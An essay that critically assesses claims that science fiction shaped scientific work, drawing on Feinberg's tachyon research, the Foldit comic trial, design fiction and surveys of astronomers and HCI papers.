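Physicists ran experiments to look for tachyons. Feinberg's Scientific American article describes one at Princeton, in which Torsten Alväger and Michael Kreisler fired gamma rays into a lead shield that might turn some of them into pairs of charged tachyons. Such tachyons would give off light in the vacuum behind the shield. They detected no tachyons, so the gamma rays were producing at most one tachyon pair for every ten thousand electron-positron pairs.

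Feinberg joined a second search, at Columbia, for tachyons without charge. These would leave no track, but physicists can calculate the mass of an unseen particle from the energy and momentum missing after a collision. For a tachyon, the square of this mass would be negative. The team found 101 negative values in some 6,000 recorded events. Most came from collisions in which an incoming particle was still moving, although the calculation assumed it was at rest. Removing the suspect events left 23, and remeasurement eliminated those too. In *Search for uncharged faster-than-light particles* (1970), Baltay, Feinberg and colleagues concluded that one of the reactions they studied produced at most two tachyons for every thousand pions, a common kind of particle. In the same year Feinberg wrote that tachyons probably did not exist.

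But the searches began before Feinberg's paper. The list in Bilaniuk's memoir starts with a report that Alväger and two colleagues made in Stockholm in 1963, four years earlier. Bilaniuk says that interest grew after Feinberg published, and he counts more than 600 publications on tachyons in the 18 years after 1962. Feinberg deserves some of the credit for that growth, but it's hard to say how much.

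The evidence that Feinberg learned to reason this way from "Beep" is even weaker. Milburn compares him with Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed in 1964 that protons and similar particles are made of quarks. Gell-Mann thought quarks might be only a mathematical convenience, but wrote that it was "fun to speculate" about how they would behave if they were real. This comparison weakens the argument about Blish, because if other theorists already reasoned this way, Feinberg didn't need to learn it from a short story. Feinberg also gave a reason from within physics, explaining that the theories of the time could describe a particle with half an electron's charge and six times its mass, but only experiments could show whether one existed.

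Physicists even had a slogan for this attitude, Gell-Mann's half-joking "totalitarian principle" that anything not forbidden is compulsory. The slogan introduces a 1969 exchange of letters in *Physics Today*, in which Bilaniuk, Brown and colleagues argued over tachyons and causality. According to Bilaniuk, Gell-Mann adapted the phrase from T. H. White, who wrote *The Once and Future King*. So a novelist did supply some of the language physicists used to discuss tachyons, but it was White rather than Blish.

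Milburn also passes over a difference between particles and plans. He describes fictions that can shape "the circumstances of their own actualization". The Service can do this for a future event by sending agents to help bring it about, and a government can do it for a policy. The experimenters at Princeton and Columbia could look for tachyons but could do nothing to make them exist.

### Tachyons in magazines and physics journals

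The later exchanges between physics and fiction are much better documented. In 1967 the novelist and biochemist Isaac Asimov wrote a column on faster-than-light travel, "Impossible, That's All!", for *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Arthur C. Clarke answered in October 1968 with "Possible, That's All!", using a manuscript Feinberg had sent him. Asimov then accepted that tachyons were of theoretical interest, but insisted that the speed of light was still a barrier between them and our universe. He admitted that he had sounded like a fuddy-duddy "left flat-footed by the advance of physics". Bilaniuk remembers the original column as a challenge to the tachyon physicists, but Milburn traces it to Asimov's irritation with a television comedy about time-travelling astronauts.

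Asimov still distinguished the physicists' work from "mere science-fictional speculation", because they had kept strictly to relativity. Milburn replies that this distinction shows how much theoretical science needs science fiction, "if only for the sake of contrast". But the same argument would show that astronomers need astrology, which they don't.

Milburn has better evidence in the physics journals. In "Tachyon Paradoxes" (1971), Lawrence Schulman drew on time-travel stories by Robert Heinlein, Michael Moorcock, Brian Aldiss and Robert Silverberg. A year later another physicist, Frank Jones, remarked that almost half the references in one recent discussion of tachyons were to science fiction. It made sense for physicists to consult these writers, who had spent decades thinking about what might happen if someone interfered with the past. Schulman claimed that his results broadly agreed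 with a consensus among them. That makes the stories a check on his reasoning, but he may have reached the results without them.

Meanwhile, novelists were borrowing tachyons from the physicists. According to Milburn, the first novel to use them in its plot was Blish's *Spock Must Die!* (1970), a *Star Trek* story in which the ship's engineer rebuilds the transporter to run on tachyons and accidentally creates a second, treacherous Spock. Benford's *Timescape* (1980), in which scientists try to send a message into the past using tachyons, was the first fiction to handle the idea with some care, according to the SF Encyclopedia.

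To write *Timescape*, Benford had to avoid the paradox he had used against reinterpretation. He took up the physicist Hugh Everett's proposal that every possible outcome of a quantum event is real, each in its own universe, but had the universe split only when a message would cause a contradiction. In 1992 Benford was astonished to find a paper in *Physical Review D* by David Deutsch of Oxford that used Everett's theory to remove the paradoxes of time travel in much the same way. Benford says he had anticipated the general idea but none of the mathematics, and he doesn't suggest that Deutsch took the idea from the novel. Deutsch could have reached it independently, since both men started from Everett's theory.

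### The Prometheus Project

Feinberg's use of fiction is clearest in his book *The Prometheus Project* (1968), because he named the novels himself. He argued that people would soon face irreversible "world-shaking decisions" because of technology, such as whether to change human biology, and that humanity should therefore choose its long-range goals first. He complained that people had not taken imaginative writing seriously enough, even though it suggested possible goals and often revealed unexpected consequences of reaching them. He cited A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* and Jack Williamson's *Dragon's Island* on remaking human nature. The book is direct evidence that a scientist worked with fiction, though he used it to think about policy rather than physics.

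Feinberg meant the plan literally. It included a Prometheus Coordinating Agency, discussions among perhaps hundreds of millions of people and, he hoped, an international convention within two years. Lewis Branscomb, the new head of the US National Bureau of Standards, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in *The need for long-range goals*. He sympathised with Feinberg's purpose but thought Feinberg understood little about politics. Branscomb wrote that Americans already agreed that poverty should end and had the money to end it, so agreeing on goals was evidently not the hard part.

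Feinberg kept up this interest for the rest of his life. In the late 1980s he became an adviser to the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its effects. *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions* (Shafer, 1990), an interview for the institute, quotes his call for the "broadest possible public debate", with organised religion taking part. Feinberg said that if he discovered how to control ageing, he would be inclined not to publish until he had a better sense of what people should do with the discovery. He also recalled that he read about Feynman's "Plenty of Room" talk in the early 1960s, found it intriguing and moved on to other things. He returned to the subject about twenty years later, after he came across a paper by Drexler.

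Milburn connects Feinberg's thinking about the future with Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), one of Feinberg's favourites, which he was recommending to another physicist by the early 1960s. In the novel, aliens who look like devils arrive to oversee the end of the human species. People in the story have feared such figures for thousands of years because they have been remembering the future. *The Prometheus Project* does not cite the novel, and the parallels Milburn draws between the two books are loose. But in a paper he gave at a conference in Geneva in 1974, Feinberg suggested that precognition, if it existed, was a kind of memory that worked forward in time. This idea is much closer to Clarke than tachyons are to Blish, and is unusual enough to make borrowing plausible. Feinberg also had a reason from physics, because the equations have time-reversed solutions that physicists normally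 discard. Milburn cites no statement by Feinberg that the idea came from Clarke.

Milburn concludes that Feinberg's science-fictional way of doing science was "never about predicting the future, as such". He means that Feinberg described possible futures to change what people did in the present, and so create conditions in which new things could happen. Feinberg similarly wrote in 1977 that people had more power than ever "to determine the future, rather than to predict it". But "never" is too strong. Shafer reports that Feinberg recalled predicting in *The Prometheus Project* that technologies of the next fifty years could fundamentally alter human life. The plan depended on that prediction, because without it nobody had any reason to hurry.

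Milburn also describes the future that Feinberg wanted as open and "unrestrained by the present". This is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's book, which asks whether people now alive should bind their descendants to present purposes. Feinberg favoured transforming human beings into something very different, and he expected that the transformed beings would not want to change back. He admitted that he had no idea how many people would agree with him. Branscomb disagreed and proposed that humanity keep its options open and preserve variety in the gene pool.

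## Foldit and other uses of Milburn's argument

Nobody can say what Feinberg would have studied if he had never read "Beep", but one of Milburn's later projects did allow a comparison. He helped write a science fiction story for Foldit, a video game that contributes to research in biochemistry, and his team gave the story to some new players but not others.

### A story for a protein game

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on the shape the chain folds into. A team at the University of Washington released Foldit in 2008 so that volunteers could help work out these shapes. Players drag parts of a simulated protein around the screen, or apply tools such as "Shake" and "Wiggle", and score points for structures that the software predicts will be stable.

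According to *Protein design by citizen scientists*, the idea for Foldit came from people who were running a protein-folding screensaver and began asking in 2006 for something more hands-on. In 2011 players took three weeks to solve the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, after researchers had failed to solve it for more than ten years. Later that year players helped redesign another enzyme, making it 18 times as active. Foldit had no story then, so these results can't be credited to science fiction.

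Other citizen science games, in which volunteers collect or analyse data for researchers, had begun to add stories, most of them science fiction. Milburn and Wills (2021) examined several in *Citizens of the future*. In *Play to Cure: Genes in Space*, from Cancer Research UK, the player pilots a spaceship through clouds of debris and collects valuable dust. The clouds are a plot of genetic data from thousands of women with breast cancer, and the dust marks anomalies.

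In 2016, the space-trading game *EVE Online* added a task in which players sorted images of human cells. Emma Lundberg, who led the research, would have been happy with 40,000 classifications a day and was still getting about 200,000 after six weeks. She credited the game's setting and rewards. But *EVE Online* already had around 500,000 players, and nobody offered those players the same task without the setting.

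Milburn and Wills cite "Modifiable Futures" in a footnote, for the point that many scientists like science fiction because it lets them try out imaginary solutions to real problems. They also write that the games "instrumentalise and modify earlier fictions in order to enable new technoscientific discoveries". Most of their article is about unpaid work. In *Forgotten Island* a woman with amnesia sorts photographs of moths for a bossy robot, who pays her in a currency she can spend only on equipment for repairing his laboratory. She eventually finds out that the laboratory is hers. One *EVE Online* player wrote a spoof news report in which biology students have to sort cells while their professors spend the proceeds on swimming pools. Milburn and Wills argue that such stories help volunteers think critically about the arrangement they have joined.

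The Foldit story had the same purpose. In *Join the Fold*, Milburn, Buse and colleagues (2023) explain that they hoped it would prompt players to reflect on science, technology and civic values, as well as make the game popular and bring in new researchers. The story is a comic, *Foldit: First Contact*, which appears between 22 training levels. In the comic, animals and plants worldwide are changing because something has altered their proteins. A new recruit, Octavia Ripley, investigates with AMINA, an artificial intelligence who represents the Foldit software, and they discover that the misfolded proteins are messages.

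The senders are intelligent machines whose technology is made of meat. They have assumed that computers run the Earth and that its living things are a communications network, and have been trying to contact AMINA. When they meet human beings, their commander refuses to believe that meat can think, a joke that echoes Terry Bisson's story "They're Made Out of Meat" (1991).

In May 2021, 44 people from Davis, California, aged 18 to 36, tried the game and answered open-ended questions about its meaning. Almost all had some higher education, and none had played Foldit before. Half connected the title with their own first encounter with the game or with proteins, and several noticed that players and aliens were doing the same thing to proteins. Nearly a fifth saw an allegory of colonialism. All said they now thought more highly of what citizen science could do. These answers show that people understood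 the story, but they are much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind, because Milburn and colleagues describe no comparison group and had asked people to look for implications.

### The trial

In *Wrapped in Story* (2023), Miller, Buse and colleagues (Milburn is the last author) tested the story on a larger scale. Between May and August 2022 they randomly assigned 1,695 new players to the ordinary game or to the version with the comic, and switched off chat so that the groups could not talk to each other. They excluded 408 players, some because of faulty records and others because they had never started the first training level. The table gives averages for the remaining players. Education mode teaches much the same material as the tutorial but is meant for classrooms, and the Science puzzles are the actual research.

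| Average per player | With story (547 players) | Without story (740 players) | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 65.8 minutes | 57.3 minutes | No |
| Tutorial levels completed | 9.16 | 8.24 | No |
| Time in tutorial | 49.3 minutes | 35.3 minutes | Yes |
| Time in Education mode | 2.7 minutes | 12.4 minutes | Yes |
| Time on Science puzzles | 8.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes | No |

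Players with the story spent 14 minutes longer in the tutorial. Miller and colleagues attribute most of this to reading the comic, but by their own averages reading took 6.2 minutes, and the other 7.8 were spent on the puzzles. The same players spent 9.7 minutes less in Education mode, so the story may mainly have moved people from one set of lessons to another. The team had predicted that the story would increase the total time people spent with the game, and they treat this as confirmed because time in the tutorial rose. But the difference in total time could easily be due to chance.

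The exclusions may also have left groups that differed in ways unrelated to the comic. If the random assignment split the players evenly, the team discarded about 300 people from the story group and only about 110 from the other. For example, if more of the people discarded from the story group were students who had gone straight to Education mode for their homework, that would explain part of the gap there.

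The Science puzzles matter most for any claim about research, but only about a fifth of each group tried one. Miller and colleagues still conclude that a story can increase involvement with "core scientific tasks", based on a later analysis of players who had completed at least one Education level. The 62 of these players who had the story averaged 53.3 minutes on Science puzzles, and the 138 without it averaged 6.9. But these two groups may differ in other ways despite the randomisation, because the story itself may have affected who went into Education mode. The team also measured only the time spent on Science puzzles, so the trial cannot show whether the story led to better or more proteins.

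There is some evidence on output from a simpler game. The makers of *Forgotten Island* also built *Happy Match*, which has the same moth-sorting task with points and no story. Miller and colleagues recount that most playtesters strongly preferred the version with the story. In a larger online study, however, *Happy Match* seems to have collected more classifications, and the quality was the same. The researchers suggested that people who come as gamers want to be immersed, while people who come to help with science would rather just do the task. Only five of the players who finished the Foldit team's story answered the closing survey, and all five said they had wanted to find out what happened.

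To isolate the story's effect, Milburn's team left Foldit's puzzles and tools unchanged. This was good experimental practice, but it means none of the biochemistry came from fiction. Neither of the 2023 papers cites "Modifiable Futures", and the project does not fit the essay's scheme very well. The essay describes scientists adapting stories for their own research, whereas this mostly literary team adapted stories for volunteers and kept the scientific task the same. According to UC Davis ModLab's *Foldit* page, the story can no longer be played online, but anyone can download it as a comic.

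### Designers and historians

The designer Julian Bleecker, who blogs at Near Future Laboratory, made the most direct use of the 2010 essay outside Milburn's own work. He read it as support for design fiction, the practice of making objects from an imagined future to think about that future. He linked the mod to the "diegetic prototype", David Kirby's term for a technology that a film shows working in its story's world. Bleecker called the two concepts "kin" because both let ideas circulate without giving priority to fact or fiction.

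They describe different work, though. A film-maker can produce a diegetic prototype of something nobody has built, and need never build it, whereas a researcher makes a mod from a story that already exists. One person can do both. John Underkoffler advised on the film *Minority Report* and later built a version of its gesture-controlled computer, which he demonstrated in 2010. He clearly knew the story, but it is hard to say whether the film influenced his research or his research influenced the film, since an adviser may bring existing work to a film.

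Bleecker's own example of a supplementary mod has the same problem as Milburn's. He mentions an invisibility cloak that he saw at the Ars Electronica festival in 2008 and finds it "evocative" of the one an undercover agent wears in Philip K. Dick's *A Scanner Darkly*. But the resemblance doesn't show whether the cloak's makers had read the novel.

Design fiction has since become a professional method. Near Future Laboratory's *What is Speculative Design* (2024) traces it to diegetic prototypes such as the tricorder, the hand-held scanner in *Star Trek*, and recommends it for product design, policy and strategic planning. Those who work this way use fiction deliberately, which shows that people can follow Milburn's idea as advice, but not whether it describes what physicists and engineers were already doing.

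Bleecker (2025) has grown more worried about what designers take from science fiction. He argues that dystopian science fiction has become an accidental design manual, because people copy the seductive look of films such as *Minority Report* and pay less attention to the warning. Milburn had observed that someone making a blueprint mod can ignore the rest of the story, and he did not treat this as a fault. Bleecker does, at least when the ignored part explains why the thing should not be built. Raulerson had made a similar complaint about nanotechnology's promoters, but in defense of the novels.

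Historians of science have shown more interest in Milburn's later work than in his scheme of mods. Rees and Morus, in *Presenting Futures Past*, introduce the volume of the journal *Osiris* that contains his study of Feinberg. They write that science fiction gives scientists conceptual and practical resources for constructing thought experiments. But they are summarising Milburn's chapter, so this should not count as independent support for his view. Their introduction does not cite the 2010 essay.

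Rees and Morus have other uses for science fiction, as evidence of how people outside science understood scientific ideas and as a model for historians, because a good novel shows an invention and a society changing each other. They even call science fiction "a form of STS in action". They have little interest in accurate prediction, since nobody can recognise a lucky guess until afterwards.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri observed scientists directly in an ethnography of planetary science, which included simulated missions to Mars. The participants often referred to the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, and the crew of a simulation in the Arctic photographed themselves re-enacting a painting of Mars by the space artist Pat Rawlings. This is better evidence than a scientist's recollection decades later, and it supports Milburn's view of scientists as fans. It would support the rest of his argument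 if the novels had also affected what the crews tested or how they tested it. Katherine Buse, who co-wrote the Foldit story, wrote about the connection between climate science and speculative worlds in "The Working Planetologist" (2020).

### How common is it?

Milburn chose his cases, so they cannot show how many scientists care about science fiction or use it. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, addressed the first question by surveying astronomers at the UK National Astronomy Meeting in July 2022. Attendees placed stickers on a poster chart with one axis running from "loathe" to "love" of science fiction and the other from "indifferent" to "influenced", meaning influence on their career or life choices. By the end of the week the chart had 239 stickers, and 643 people had attended in person. Stanway counted 223 respondents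 (93%) as interested in science fiction and 164 (69%) as influenced by it. Six people said it had influenced them strongly although they disliked it.

Stanway acknowledges that nobody supervised the poster and that science fiction fans may have been more likely to stop, since the poster was about science fiction. She thinks most of the people who didn't respond never saw it, because there were about 180 posters in a crowded hall. An earlier poll of her own group at the University of Warwick had a much better response rate. About 45 people were in the group, 36 answered, and 29 of those chose at least one kind of science fiction. Several added that their interest in science had come first, or that the Moon landings and factual television had mattered more.

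The survey gives good support to Milburn's suggestion that scientists are fans like any others, but it does not test what they do with their enthusiasm at work. Stanway's other evidence suggests that much of it goes into names. Astronomers have a supernova code called TARDIS, after the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and software called BATMAN for analysing the changing light of stars that have planets. Two cosmologists named a model of the expanding universe "Cardassian" after a *Star Trek* species that wants to take over the universe. Like Orac, the talking molecule-builder in Second Life, these are jokes, and the work would have been the same without them. The report on HabEx, a proposed NASA space telescope, notes that five of its nine primary targets have a connection with popular culture, but Stanway explains that this did not influence their selection.

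Boissier (2024), in *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers and Science Fiction*, repeated the survey in France with an online form and got only 110 answers, from a meeting of about 500 people and a mailing list of about 2,000. Of those who answered, 88% liked science fiction, but only 46% both liked it and felt that it had influenced them, compared with 66% in Britain. Boissier tentatively suggests that the French do not take the genre very seriously and are therefore less willing to admit its influence. The methods differed and the sample was small, so the gap may not be real. If he is right, though, a physicist's readiness to credit a story would depend partly on how respectable science fiction is where the physicist works, which would affect all of Milburn's cases that rest on interviews.

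Published papers offer a way round this, because they record what researchers thought worth mentioning at the time. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers in this field design how people operate computers, and their work ought to suit Milburn's argument well, since films are full of imaginary interfaces. The search covered six spellings of "science fiction" and found 83 papers from 1982 to 2017. In 31 of these the mention was irrelevant, as when a participant in a study of internet searches liked science fiction books. That left 52 papers, fewer than one in a hundred of those searched, and only 21 of them named a particular film, book or author.

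The true figure is probably higher. A paper that discussed *Star Trek* without using the words "science fiction" would not appear in the results, and neither would one that took an idea from a film without saying so. But many of the 52 mention fiction without using it for anything. Some note that robots once found only in stories are becoming real. A 2009 paper on conflict between people and computer agents takes its title from the computer's refusal to obey in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Jordan and colleagues also found that 33 of the 83 papers came from the last three years they studied, but the conference had grown a great deal since 1982, so some increase was to be expected.

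A few of the papers come closer to what Milburn had in mind. In one, Krekhov and colleagues suggest taking hand gestures for controlling a computer from popular science fiction films. Film-makers have to invent gestures that an audience will understand without explanation, and designers of real interfaces need the same thing. This works even if the imaginary computer is impossible, because the film-makers have already tried the gesture out on the public.
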